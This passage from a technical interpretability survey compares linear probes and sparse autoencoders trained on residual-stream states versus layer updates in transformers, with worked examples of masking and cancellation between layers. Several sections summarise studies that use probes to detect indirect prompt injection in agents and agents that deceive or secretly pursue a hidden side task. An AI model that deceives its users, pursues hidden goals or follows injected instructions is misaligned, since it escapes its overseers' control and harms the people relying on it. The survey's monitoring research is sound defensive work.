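The example also shows why subtracting the accuracies of separate probes can understate what a state contributes. The old state $h_l$ contains no information about the label, so a probe on it alone gets 50%, 13 points below a probe on $h_{l+1}$. Yet giving a probe both states raises accuracy from 63% to 98%, because the probe can then subtract $h_l$ from $h_{l+1}$. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures this kind of gain. It defines a vector's contribution as the drop in prediction loss when a probe receives the vector and a baseline rather than the baseline alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that for continuous labels this is the gain in $R^2$, the share of the label's variance that the probe explains. Extra information never lowers $R^2$ for an ideal predictor, but it can for a real probe trained on limited data.

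Masking is a bigger problem for methods that don't use labels. Along $w$, the label accounts for 80% of the update's variance (1 of 1.25) and about 10% of the state's (1 of 10.25). A probe is trained to find whatever predicts the label, even if it accounts for little of the variance. Methods that fit variance, such as principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders, reduce their error most by capturing whatever varies most. The label contributes the same absolute variance to both vectors, but the state has more other content to represent with a limited number of components or latents. Rescaling all vectors to a standard length before training further reduces the penalty for ignoring the label in the state.

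*Write Back the Δ* (2026) offers indirect evidence that inherited content gets in the way. Its method runs a model over the same tokens again, feeding content from a deeper layer back into a shallower one. Feeding back only the increment between the two depths helped more than feeding back the full deeper state, and feeding back the shallower state helped little or not at all. However, the test measured how useful each vector was to the model, not how readable it was. The shallower layer already has the inherited content, so adding a second copy could do harm even if that content masked nothing.

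### Cancellation between layers

A later write can also remove an earlier one. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents a case in a four-layer model, where six of the eight attention heads in layer 2 together remove 90.7% of the output of one head in layer 0 by writing against it. The researchers measured how much of the early head's output remained in the stream, with 1 meaning all of it. The figure was 0.12 after layer 2's attention block, but 0.91 when they stopped the erasing heads from copying the early head's output. A researcher who started from the states after layer 2 would therefore miss most of what the early head had written. Such erasure can also mislead attribution methods that credit each write separately.

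Partial cancellation is common in larger models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the block deltas of different layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the deltas of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, while deltas from layers further apart were mostly orthogonal or positively correlated. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the effect. In OLMo 7B, it appeared only after about a fifth of pretraining. The later layer responds directly to the earlier one. When the researchers scaled up the earlier delta in the later layer's input, the later layer's opposition to it grew almost in proportion.

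Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer writes candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the two wrong ones. If so, updates would be a good place to look for hidden features, because they would contain many possibilities that never reach the output. They did not test the proposal. Their main evidence for selective removal is that the next layer almost fully reversed some directions of the previous layer's update and strengthened others.

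Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, tested this and found that most of the cancellation depends little on what the earlier layer wrote. In the next layer's input, they replaced the earlier write with other vectors of the same length and reran the layer. They then calculated how much cancellation would remain if the layer damped the real write only as much as the replacement. In the six models that cancel most, 55% to 70% would remain when the replacement was a random direction, and 88% to 102% when it was a random vector with the same covariance as the earlier layer's writes. The next layer therefore writes against the whole range of directions that the earlier layer tends to use, whatever the current token is. The mixed pattern of reversal and strengthening also appeared when the replacement was another token's write.

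The main cause is a detail of gated MLPs. In such an MLP, neuron $k$ writes

$$\phi(g_k \cdot z)\,(u_k \cdot z)\,d_k$$

where $z$ is the normalised input, $g_k$ and $u_k$ are input weights, and $d_k$ is the direction the neuron writes. The function $\phi$ acts as a gate. Most current models use SiLU or GELU for it, and both are slightly negative when their input is below zero. Suppose the gate is nearly closed, with $\phi = -0.2$, and the neuron reads a value of 2 along $u_k$. It then adds −0.4 times $d_k$. If $d_k$ points roughly the same way as $u_k$, the neuron has written a small negative copy of what it read. Between 62% and 83% of the gates are closed at a typical token, so these copies add up. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the negative values to zero in one MLP at a time, the average cosine rose from −0.18 to −0.03 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and from −0.22 to +0.03 in Llama-3.2-1B.

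They also looked for rejection inside the write, sorting its parts by whether each raised or lowered the model's prediction loss. In seven models, the next MLP damped the two groups at rates within 2.5% of each other. To check that the test could detect a difference, they added an artificial mechanism that removed a quarter of the most harmful parts, and the test detected it in every model. The evidence is weaker for models that cancel little, where a random direction accounts for only 40% to 50% of the effect. The averages also don't rule out selective removal of a few features. The next MLP damped directions that raise the scores of particular words 1.04 to 1.14 times as much when the words did not fit the context as when they did.

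A negative cosine between neighbouring updates is therefore poor evidence of rejected candidates. The cancellation is also too small to hide a typical write. In the five models with the largest net effect, the next layer removed 14% to 24% of the previous write, so at least three quarters remained in the following state. A claim of near-complete erasure, as in the four-layer model, needs separate evidence for each feature.

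### Cancellation inside one layer

The MLP can cancel what attention writes in the same layer, so comparing the states before and after the layer doesn't reveal the write. Suppose the attention block copies a bit $b$ from an earlier position and adds it along $w$. The MLP combines $b$ with a bit $x$ already at this position, writes $x \oplus b$ along another direction, and subtracts $b$ along $w$. The changes along $w$ are $+b$ from attention and $-b$ from the MLP, which sum to zero.

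| Vector | Amount of $b$ along $w$ |
|---|---|
| State entering, $h_l$ | 0 |
| Attention write, $a_l$ | $b$ |
| Mid state, $\hat h_l$ | $b$ |
| MLP write, $m_l$ | $-b$ |
| Next state, $h_{l+1}$ | 0 |
| Block delta, $\Delta_l$ | 0 |

The layer has used $b$ as an intermediate value and cleaned up after itself. Most published dictionaries for the residual stream read boundary states, and along $w$ the block delta is as empty as they are. The component writes show the bit clearly. So does the mid state, which means that even here the feature is not confined to updates. (A probe with access to both $x$ and $x \oplus b$ could still work out $b$ from the next state, but not with a linear readout.)

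Patrawala and colleagues found that MLP writes tend to oppose the attention write of the same layer. The leak through closed gates probably contributes, since an MLP's write opposes much of its input, which includes the attention write. Both studies report averages over whole writes, and neither identifies a feature that one layer writes and then removes completely. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the MLP could cancel $b$ only by predicting it from $h_l$.

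### Short-lived features

A feature that layer 10 writes and layer 13 removes is present in $h_{11}$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{13}$. A researcher with dictionaries for $h_8$, $h_{16}$ and $h_{24}$ will not see it, and neither will one who studies the delta from $h_8$ to $h_{16}$. Updates alone do not solve this sampling problem, because only two block deltas show the feature, compared with three states. If a researcher samples every eighth layer from a random starting point, the chance of catching the feature is 3/8 with states and 2/8 with deltas. The difference is larger for a feature that lasts 20 layers, because it will always be present in at least one state sampled at that spacing. Updates help when the researcher records every layer, because they show which layers wrote and removed the feature.

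It is uncertain how many layers real features last. Lindsey and colleagues trained another crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model and measured each latent's strength at a layer by the length of its direction there. Most latents were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually but sometimes abruptly, and many kept substantial strength across most of the model. *fmxcoders* casts doubt on this measure. It found that in standard crosscoders these lengths are spread evenly over the layers, even though one or two layers drive each latent's activity on average.

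*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream* used interventions instead, removing SAE latents one at a time and recording which latents changed in the next layer. For the text "Copyright (C", one chain of latents for being inside parentheses ran from layer 3 to layer 7 of the 12-layer model, and another for words that begin with C ran from layer 1 to layer 10. The method keeps only the strongest effects, so a chain may end before its feature does. The author considers the validation weak, partly because removing the same latents from unrelated text changed the output too.

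### Features that only states show

A layer's update doesn't show features that the layer leaves alone. If the embedding puts a word's language into the stream and no later block changes it, that feature is present in every state but missing from every update. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, estimated how much content persists in this way. They fitted linear maps that predict a later state from an earlier one at the same position, then checked how well the maps predicted individual SAE features. When the later state was at layer 10, maps from one or four layers earlier explained over 95% of the variance for a significant number of features. Prediction worsened over longer distances. They estimated that a linear map could carry 2,198 directions to layer 10 from the layer just before it, and 1,291 from ten layers earlier.

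A good linear prediction means that the later feature is a linear function of the earlier state. Layers may have left the feature alone, rotated it, or combined it with others. When the prediction is bad, an MLP may have computed something new, but attention may also have brought the feature from another position. The study covers a single model.

Many small updates can also add up to a feature that is hard to detect in any single update. Suppose 25 layers each add the label along the same direction at a strength of 0.2, each with independent noise of variance 0.25. A probe on any one of these updates is right 66% of the time. In their sum, the label has a strength of 5 and the noise has a variance of 6.25, so a probe is right 98% of the time. The label accounts for about 14% of the variance along that direction in each update and 80% in the sum, the reverse of the pattern in the masking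 example.

*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) describes a real direction that builds up gradually. Every layer's average write points partly along it. After the researchers removed it at layer 6, the state's alignment with it was still below its usual level at layer 18 and recovered by layers 26 to 30. This direction is a constant background, so it carries little information about any particular input, but it shows that the stream can accumulate something that no single layer supplies. Updates also overlap across layers. When *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* applied its measure to updates instead of states, the result stayed below 16% of the number of layers in every completed model. Many layers can build one feature together only if their updates overlap, but the overlap does not show that any particular feature arises that way.

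Other features appear only when an update is added to the existing state. Suppose the state has a bit $x$ along $w$ and an update adds a bit $y$ along the same direction. The next state's value along $w$ is then 0, 1 or 2, and a threshold of 1.5 identifies the cases where both bits are 1. If the bits are independent and uniform, a classifier that sees only the update can reach at most 75% accuracy, the same as always guessing "no". Similarly, when an update corrects a stored 3 to a 5 by adding 2, only the new state shows the result.

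### Old content in a new write

A probe can find a label in a layer's update even if the layer did not compute it. Suppose a layer adds 5% of the existing state back to the stream. A linear probe can multiply the update by 20, so it will find every label there that it finds in the state, with the same accuracy. A negative copy works just as well, because the probe can reverse the sign. The leak through closed gates makes such copies a normal part of MLP writes. Lindsey and colleagues found that features appearing both before and after an MLP had only weakly related directions on the two sides, which suggests that MLPs also pass on many old features along new directions.

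The cosine between an update and the state gives some warning. Curth and colleagues found that it rises in later layers of most pretrained models, where labels in updates are therefore more likely to be old. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the depth at which the average cosine turns positive to compare models and datasets. But a cosine describes the whole vector. An update nearly at right angles to the state can still contain a rescaled copy of one feature. (The comparison should also use the state before the update. Compared with the state after it, an update that is half as long as the old state and at right angles to it has a cosine of 0.45, simply because the new state contains the update.)

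Comparing probes gives a more specific test. If an update is a linear function of $h_l$, every linear probe on the update is also a linear probe on $h_l$, so with enough data the best probe on the update cannot score higher than the best probe on $h_l$. A clearly higher score for the update is therefore evidence that the layer computed something nonlinear or brought in content from another position. For an MLP write, the comparison should be with the mid state, which already includes what attention brought in. The test is less reliable with limited data, because a probe may learn more easily from the update simply due to its having less unrelated content.

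## Training probes on updates and on states

To compare updates with states fairly, a researcher needs probes that differ only in their input vector. The researcher first chooses which token positions and layers to read and what label to predict, such as whether a prompt contains a hidden instruction. They then record states and updates from the same runs, put them on comparable scales and fit linear probes. Finally, they test the probes on a different kind of input from the training data.

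The token position where a probe reads can matter more than whether it reads states or updates. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained state probes to detect indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent retrieves, such as an email or web page. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). In Qwen3-8B, probes at the best layer scored 0.973 to 0.980 at four tokens around the start of the model's turn, but only 0.794 after the model had written its tool call. The best layer also varied between models, from layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B to layer 92 of 93 in Kimi-K3, so comparing probes at one fixed layer is risky.

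States and updates should come from the same runs, because a model that samples its text may write something different the second time. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) uses one recipe to train probes at 270 combinations of layer and site in world action models, which predict both how a scene will change and what a robot should do. The sites include the MLP's write to the residual stream and the stream after each addition. The recipe standardises every coordinate with the training data's mean and standard deviation, and tests each probe on scenes that were not in its training set.

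Scaling matters because linear probes usually include a penalty on large weights. If one layer writes the same content as another at a fifth of the strength, its probe needs weights five times as large, which makes a squared penalty 25 times as large. Standardising removes most of this difference between layers but can create one between updates and states. In the masking example of the previous section, suppose $w$ is a single coordinate. A probe that reads the label by subtracting one standardised state from the other then needs (9 + 10.25)/1.25, or about 15, times as much squared weight as a probe on the standardised update. With the same penalty strength for both, the probe on the update would perform better even though the two states contain the same information. Equal regularisation should therefore mean using validation data to choose each probe's penalty separately from the same range.

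### Four probes for each layer

For a block delta, the four inputs are the state before the layer, the state after it, the delta, and the two states joined into one vector. For an MLP write, the mid state replaces the state before the layer. A linear probe on the joined states can do the subtraction itself, so comparing it with a probe on the update shows whether the update has an advantage over states in general or only over single states.

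| State before | State after | Update | Both states joined | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | High | The layer computed the label or brought it from another position, and the next state shows it too. |
| Low | Low | High | High | The layer wrote the label, but older content masks it in the next state. |
| Low | Low | High | Low | The joined probe has too few examples or too strong a penalty. |
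| High | High | High | High | The update may contain a rescaled copy of old content. |
| High | High | Low | High | An earlier layer wrote the label and this layer left it alone. |
| High | Low | High | High | The layer removed the label by writing against it. |
| Low | High | Low | High | The label depends on old and new content together. |
| Low | Low | Low | High | Old content masks the label in the update as well. |

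The second row is the result to look for when searching for features hidden in single states. The first row is still useful because it shows where the label became readable, but a probe on the next state would have found the same feature.

A researcher can test whether the joined probe's larger number of weights reduces its accuracy by joining the next state to the earlier state of a different, randomly chosen example. A probe trained on this input has just as many weights, but half of its input is useless. If it does worse than a probe on the next state alone, the extra weights are reducing accuracy.

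When all four scores are high, the researcher can check for old content by using a linear regression to predict the update probe's output on each example from the state before the layer. If the regression explains nearly all of the variation in that output on new examples, the probe is mostly detecting something that was already linearly accessible before the layer.

### Abstract rules in two vocabularies

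The rule probe of Zhang, Shen and colleagues is the clearest example of a linear probe on block deltas. They used six four-word rules: AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB. Each prompt gave two complete examples of a rule and then the first three words of a third. For each rule, they wrote 20 prompts from one set of words and 20 more from a second set that shared no words with the first.

At each layer, they recorded $\Delta_l$ at the last position and trained a probe to identify the rule from it. They trained the probe on one vocabulary and tested it on the other, then swapped the vocabularies and averaged the two accuracies. A probe that had only learned which words went with which rule would fail this test.

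Zhang, Shen and colleagues also trained a second probe on the same deltas to predict the last visible word. Since the two vocabularies share no words, they trained and tested this probe separately within each vocabulary, using three-fold cross-validation. They first reduced the deltas to at most 200 dimensions, which discards almost nothing because each vocabulary has only 120 prompts.

In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the rule was highest in the intermediate layers, while accuracy on the word did not follow this pattern. The other four models, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, showed broadly the same result, though it was less clear in Gemma. The paper plots these accuracies as curves but doesn't give the numbers in its text or tables.

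The right baseline for those curves is 50%, rather than the 17% expected from guessing blindly among six rules. The three visible words of the last example narrow the choice to two rules, since AAB can only begin AABA or AABB, and the same holds for ABA and ABB. A probe could therefore reach 50% without information about the two complete examples. Only accuracy above that level shows that the update contains information from those earlier examples.

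The word probe is an imperfect control. It has a different number of classes and an easier test, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Updates also omit whatever a layer leaves unchanged, so low accuracy on the word is expected from updates in general, and the middle states could still contain the word.

A state probe on the same prompts would have settled this, but Zhang, Shen and colleagues did not train one. They used states only to measure how many dimensions the vectors occupy and how similar their arrangement is across the two vocabularies. That similarity was also highest away from the outer layers, which suggests that states reflect the rule too. However, the prompts for this measurement mixed three-word and four-word rules, so length could account for some of the similarity. The design thus cannot show any advantage for updates, because the rule might be just as readable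 in $h_l$ or $h_{l+1}$. (Their layer-removal experiments address a different question, which is whether later layers depend on what the middle layers write.)

Accuracy in the depth profile could also partly reflect the length of the updates, because the probes used the same penalty at every layer and the description of the method mentions no rescaling. High scores at ten successive layers could come from one layer computing the rule and the other nine passing on copies of the result.

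State probes do work on a similar task. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to complete ABA and ABB patterns. They fitted linear decoders to the state at the last position under one rule and tested them under the other. In early layers, the decoders transferred according to whether a token played the role of A or B. In later layers, they transferred according to which token was the correct answer, with the switch in the middle layers. A general language model is a harder case, because these models were trained only on this task and their states had little unrelated content that could mask a role.

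### The same classifier on states and on updates

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct comparison. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence one vector at a time, to judge whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. One version received the states from every layer at every token, and the other received the block deltas. The table gives each version's accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B, on the training dataset's test questions and averaged over eight other datasets.

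| Training dataset | States, same dataset | Deltas, same dataset | States, other datasets | Deltas, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 84.9 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 79.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 90.8 | 89.1 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 87.2 | 90.8 | 69.9 | 76.8 |

Probes on deltas did clearly better than probes on states after training on OpenBookQA, clearly worse after ARC-Challenge, and about equally well on other datasets after ARC-Easy. Results were also mixed for toxic language, where the researchers trained probes on RealToxicityPrompts and tested them on ToxiGen, whose toxicity is more implicit. Deltas scored 0.4 to 2.2 points higher than states in three models and 1.2 points lower in Qwen2.5-14B. On the standard RealToxicityPrompts test, states scored 2.4 to 9.4 points higher in all four models.

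The full sequence of states determines every delta, and an LSTM can learn to subtract one vector from the next. Any advantage for deltas must therefore come from what the classifier learns from limited data. Damirchi and colleagues argue that subtraction removes persistent content about particular words, which the classifier could otherwise use as a shortcut. The toxicity results fit this explanation fairly well, but the ARC-Challenge result goes against it. The much larger advantage they report over a linear probe is weak evidence that updates help, because that probe read a single middle layer, and the LSTM also beat it when trained on states.

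Probes have done better on the outputs of individual components. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recognise conversations that seek help with biological or chemical weapons. For each type of vector, they joined the activations of all layers. They scored the probes with a version of AUROC that gives extra weight to low false-positive rates. In the chemical domain, MLP outputs beat residual-stream states by 12 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 6.6 in Qwen3-8B and 10.9 in Gemma 2 9B. In the biological domain, the best component output beat the states by 1.5 to 3.6 points.

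These gaps are the strongest evidence here that a supervised probe can do better when it reads writes. One possible reason is that the joined states determine each block delta but not how it divides between attention and MLP, so if those two writes cancel within a layer, the state probe could miss something. Another is that all probes were trained with the same learning rate, which suits vectors of some sizes better than others. A probe on the joined mid states and next states would help separate these explanations, because it could reconstruct every MLP write.

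The gap was smaller in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), which tested Llama 3.1 8B on categories of harmful content. Probes on attention outputs averaged 90% accuracy, compared with 89% for probes on the residual stream. On data from a different distribution, the averages were 65% and 60%. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), probes for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were most accurate in the middle layers for both MLP outputs and states, so for that label either choice would have led a researcher to the same part of the model.

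### Detecting hallucination from how layers change the stream

A probe can also use a summary of the update instead of the update itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, reduce each layer's change to a single number, the ICR score (for "information contribution to residual stream"), and use these numbers to detect hallucinations. For the token at position $i$, they first measure how far the update points along the state at each position $j$ in the context:

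$$p_{i,j} = \frac{\Delta^{(i)} \cdot h^{(j)}}{\lVert h^{(j)} \rVert}$$

A softmax turns these values into a distribution over positions. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between this distribution and the layer's attention scores, averaged over heads:

$$\mathrm{ICR}_i = \mathrm{JSD}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(p_i),\, \mathrm{Attn}_i\big)$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the update's projections onto three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the attention scores are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.30, out of a maximum of 0.69 with natural logarithms. The actual method uses only the tokens with the highest attention scores.

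Zhang, Hu and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drove the update and a high score as a sign that the MLP did. This is doubtful, because a head's matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ can map the source state to a quite different direction. An update that came entirely from attention could therefore have a high score. The score may still be useful for detection even if this interpretation is wrong.

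To classify an answer, the method averages each layer's scores over tokens and passes the averages to a neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters. The strongest baseline was SAPLMA, a classifier with about 110,000 parameters that takes a hidden state as input. The table lists the ICR Probe's AUROC first and SAPLMA's second.

| Model | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
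| Gemma 2 9B | 0.844 / 0.810 | 0.814 / 0.718 | 0.841 / 0.819 | 0.800 / 0.775 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.800 / 0.780 | 0.746 / 0.693 | 0.792 / 0.775 | 0.768 / 0.823 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.760 / 0.724 | 0.763 / 0.711 | 0.798 / 0.770 | 0.733 / 0.765 |

The ICR Probe won 10 of the 12 comparisons and lost on TriviaQA with Qwen and Llama. It averaged 0.788, compared with 0.763 for SAPLMA. Among the other baselines, probes that estimate uncertainty about an answer's meaning averaged 0.685, length-normalised entropy 0.678, perplexity 0.632, and LLM-check, which needs no training, 0.553.

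The ICR Probe is therefore a good detector for its size, but its performance is only indirect evidence about updates. It uses information from all layers and from the attention scores, which SAPLMA lacks, and either difference could explain the gain. A fairer test would compute the same kind of score from states instead of updates. The method also discards the update's direction, so it cannot show which feature a layer wrote.

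### What joined layers can reveal about updates

Dong and colleagues found that joining the states of neighbouring layers did not, on average, improve linear probes for prompt injection. Joining should often help if updates contain much information that is hard to read from a single state. They compared probes on one layer with probes on three adjacent layers joined together, using test data in which the tasks, attacks and agent instructions were all new. Across layers 4, 12, 18 and 24, joining lowered the mean AUROC from 0.964 to 0.956. The lowest of the four results dropped from 0.948 to 0.921, while the highest hardly changed.

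Subtracting each of three adjacent states from the next gives two block deltas, so the joined probe could have used either delta if it had made prompt injection much easier to detect. The joined probe could also have matched the single-layer probe by giving the other two states zero weight. Its drop in performance must therefore come from training, where it had three times as many weights to fit, or from the shift between training and test data.

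For the same reason, the result does not rule out an advantage for updates. Dong and colleagues did not train a probe directly on a delta, though such a probe would have had only a third as many weights. The result also does not cover separate attention and MLP writes, which cannot be determined from boundary states. Joining states had little room to improve on single states, which already gave 0.964. It might help much more with a label that is hard to read from single states.

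Recent probes for deception and sabotage also read states. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model said something it believed to be false. Their strongest probes detected AI agents pursuing a hidden side task in the SHADE-Arena benchmark with an AUROC of 0.987. All the probes used activations from six layers, spread evenly between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. One design joins these activations before a linear projection, so it can form deltas over several layers but not the delta of any single layer. The probes in Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also start from residual-stream activations. These results show that states are enough for some difficult labels, but not that updates would do worse.

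### Small samples and many candidates

A researcher who tries many layers and reports the best one will overstate that layer's accuracy. Suppose every layer of a 32-layer model has a true accuracy of 70% and the test set has 200 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 77% on average, and the best of 1,024 attention heads about 80%. The actual inflation is smaller because layers are tested on the same examples, which makes their errors correlated. A search over head writes can still appear to beat a search over states when the two are equally good, because it chooses from more candidates.

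To avoid an inflated score, researchers can choose the layer or head on validation data and then test that choice once on fresh data. Dong and colleagues chose the best layer for each model on the test split. They present those results as a description of where the signal is strongest, and recommend that anyone deploying a probe use a separate calibration set.

A nearly perfect score can be misleading when the dataset is small. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a probe that detects malicious instructions on a computer-use agent's screen. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.998 on 20 test trajectories out of 80, with a 95% interval of 0.991 to 1.000. Follow-up tests, including a baseline that used only four metadata values and a test with visually matched overlays, indicated that the probe could be relying on surface properties such as the amount of text on the screen. The narrow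 interval doesn't rule this out, because it accounts only for sampling variation.

Dong and colleagues found a related problem when they trained on few examples. The probe's performance rose quickly on the training data but lagged on new kinds of attack, and the gap narrowed as they added data. With 256 training examples, the probe reached 0.909 on the hardest test.

A comparison of updates and states should therefore include several training-set sizes. If the update probe performs better at 100 examples but a probe on the state after the layer matches it as the dataset grows, the update was only easier to learn from. If the probe on that state still performs worse but a probe on the joined states matches the update probe, masking is the better explanation.

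## Training sparse dictionaries on states and on updates

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can find features that a researcher doesn't already have in mind. But masking affects it more, so what it finds depends more on whether it is trained on states or updates.

### What the loss favours at each site

The basic SAE loss is the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' activations. Suppose a feature has a direction of its own and strength $s$ whenever it is active. Without a latent for it, the dictionary makes a squared error of $s^2$ on each of those tokens. With a latent of its own, the best activation is $s - \lambda/2$, and the loss falls by

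$$\left(s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

Let $\lambda$ be 0.4. A latent for an old feature of strength 3 lowers the loss by 7.84 on each active token, while a latent for a newly written feature of strength 0.5 lowers it by 0.09. A dictionary with few spare latents will represent the old feature first unless the new one is active about 87 times as often. A new feature with strength below 0.2 gets no latent, no matter how wide the dictionary is.

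Suppose the layer's update is a fifth as long as the state. Researchers often rescale training vectors to a standard length, which makes the new feature five times as strong in the update dictionary as in the state dictionary. Its strength in the update dictionary is then 2.5, and its latent lowers the loss by 5.29, compared with 0.09 in the state dictionary. Many recent SAEs replace the penalty with a limit of $k$ active latents per vector. When such an SAE is trained on states, the new feature competes for one of the $k$ places with everything that earlier layers left in the state.

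Updates have dominant content of their own, such as the negative copies that closed gates leak into MLP writes, and a dictionary will use latents for that too. A dictionary trained on attention writes learns patterns in what heads copy from other positions, while one trained on MLP writes learns patterns in what neurons add together. A dictionary trained on states learns from the sum of the embedding and all these writes.

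### A public set of dictionaries for several sites

Training SAEs at every site of a large model takes a lot of compute, so most researchers start from published ones. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the state after the MLP in every layer, as well as transcoders. Each site has SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, trained with a target of about 10 or 100 active latents per token. Four layers in each model have a larger selection, including state SAEs with up to a million latents. Each dictionary also has a version for the instruction-tuned model, fine-tuned on that model's own replies to users.

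The MLP dictionaries read the vector after Gemma's second normalisation, so they describe exactly what the MLP adds to the stream. The attention dictionaries read the joined outputs of the heads before the matrix $W_O$, so their directions do not lie in the residual stream. Comparing a latent's direction $d$ with a direction in the stream requires computing $\gamma \odot (W_O d)$, using the $\gamma$ of the normalisation that follows. The attention dictionaries show which heads a latent draws on, because each head has its own section of the vector, but they may use latents for content that $W_O$ shrinks or discards. None of the SAEs reads the mid state or the block delta.

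McDougall and colleagues tested the SAEs by replacing the model's vectors with reconstructions. Replacing states raised the model's prediction loss more than replacing MLP or attention outputs, although the SAEs left a similar share of variance unexplained at all three sites. The larger increase doesn't mean that the latents for states are worse. If a state is five times as long as an update and each reconstruction misses 20% of the squared length, the squared error in the state is 25 times as large. Replacing a state can also distort everything that earlier layers wrote, while replacing an update leaves the rest of the stream intact.

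### Three sites and words with several meanings

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) compared the three sites directly in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. They trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on the attention output, the MLP output and the state at layer 4 of GPT-2 small. They tested these SAEs on 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". The shared word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For each pair, they checked whether the same latent was the most active one at the shared word in both sentences.

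Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs in which the most active latent differs, and recall is the share of same-meaning pairs in which it is the same. Precision is the share of pairs with the same most active latent that also have the same meaning, and F1 combines precision with recall. The attention SAE had markedly higher specificity than the other two but a lower F1. For comparison, a public SAE for GPT-2 small scored 0.94 on recall, 0.73 on F1 and 0.38 on specificity, so its most active latent was the same for 62% of the different-meaning pairs.

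Minegishi and colleagues conclude that attention helps to distinguish the meanings of a word. This is plausible, since the other words in the sentence determine the meaning and only attention can bring in information from them, but the scores don't establish it. Minegishi and colleagues calculate that an SAE with randomly active latents would have a specificity of almost exactly 1 and an F1 of almost 0, because its top latent would nearly always change.

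A milder version of this problem could produce the observed pattern. Suppose the top latent changes on a fixed share of pairs, whether or not the meaning differs. Raising that share from 10% to 80% raises specificity from 0.10 to 0.80 but lowers F1 from 0.64 to 0.29. An attention write varies with the surrounding words even when the meaning stays the same, so its top latent may change more often. Minegishi and colleagues recommend accuracy or F1 over specificity as a single measure, and the attention SAE had the lowest F1. The three SAEs also used the same sparsity penalty, which suppresses more features in short vectors than in long ones unless training rescales the vectors.

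### Following features from layer to layer

A researcher cannot tell from an SAE trained on one site whether a feature is new there. That requires a criterion for when features at two depths count as the same, and the available methods use different criteria.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the states from every layer, treating each state as a separate example. A latent therefore has the same direction at every layer. They divided the reconstruction error at each layer by that layer's variance, since the long vectors of late layers would otherwise dominate training. Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but for a single token they were usually active at just one. Lawson and colleagues had expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on.

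Lawson and colleagues measured this by treating the layer at which a latent is active as a random variable. In Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, 54% to 86% of the variable's total variance came from individual latents being active at different layers. Only about 1% of that variance occurred within a single token. So a typical latent might be active at layer 3 on one token and at layer 9 on another, but rarely at both on the same token.

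This seems to conflict with the finding of Szablewski and Masiak that a linear map can predict many features several layers ahead. The two results are compatible if features persist but their directions change, so that one latent switches off and another takes over while the model keeps the information. Because only $k$ = 32 latents can be active at once, new content may also displace an old feature. When Lawson and colleagues applied a learned map beforehand to make the layers' coordinates more alike, latents stayed active over more layers per token in two of the three models they tested, but the overall pattern was similar.

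A crosscoder allows the direction to change, because each latent has a separate direction for each layer:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}} h_l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h_l = W^l_{\text{dec}} f + b^l_{\text{dec}}$$

A latent represents the same feature at two layers if it helps reconstruct both layers on the same inputs. Lindsey and colleagues found that a latent's direction was more stable across layers than chance would predict, but often drifted considerably even where the latent stayed strong. This drift supports the explanation above for the short-lived latents in multi-layer SAEs.

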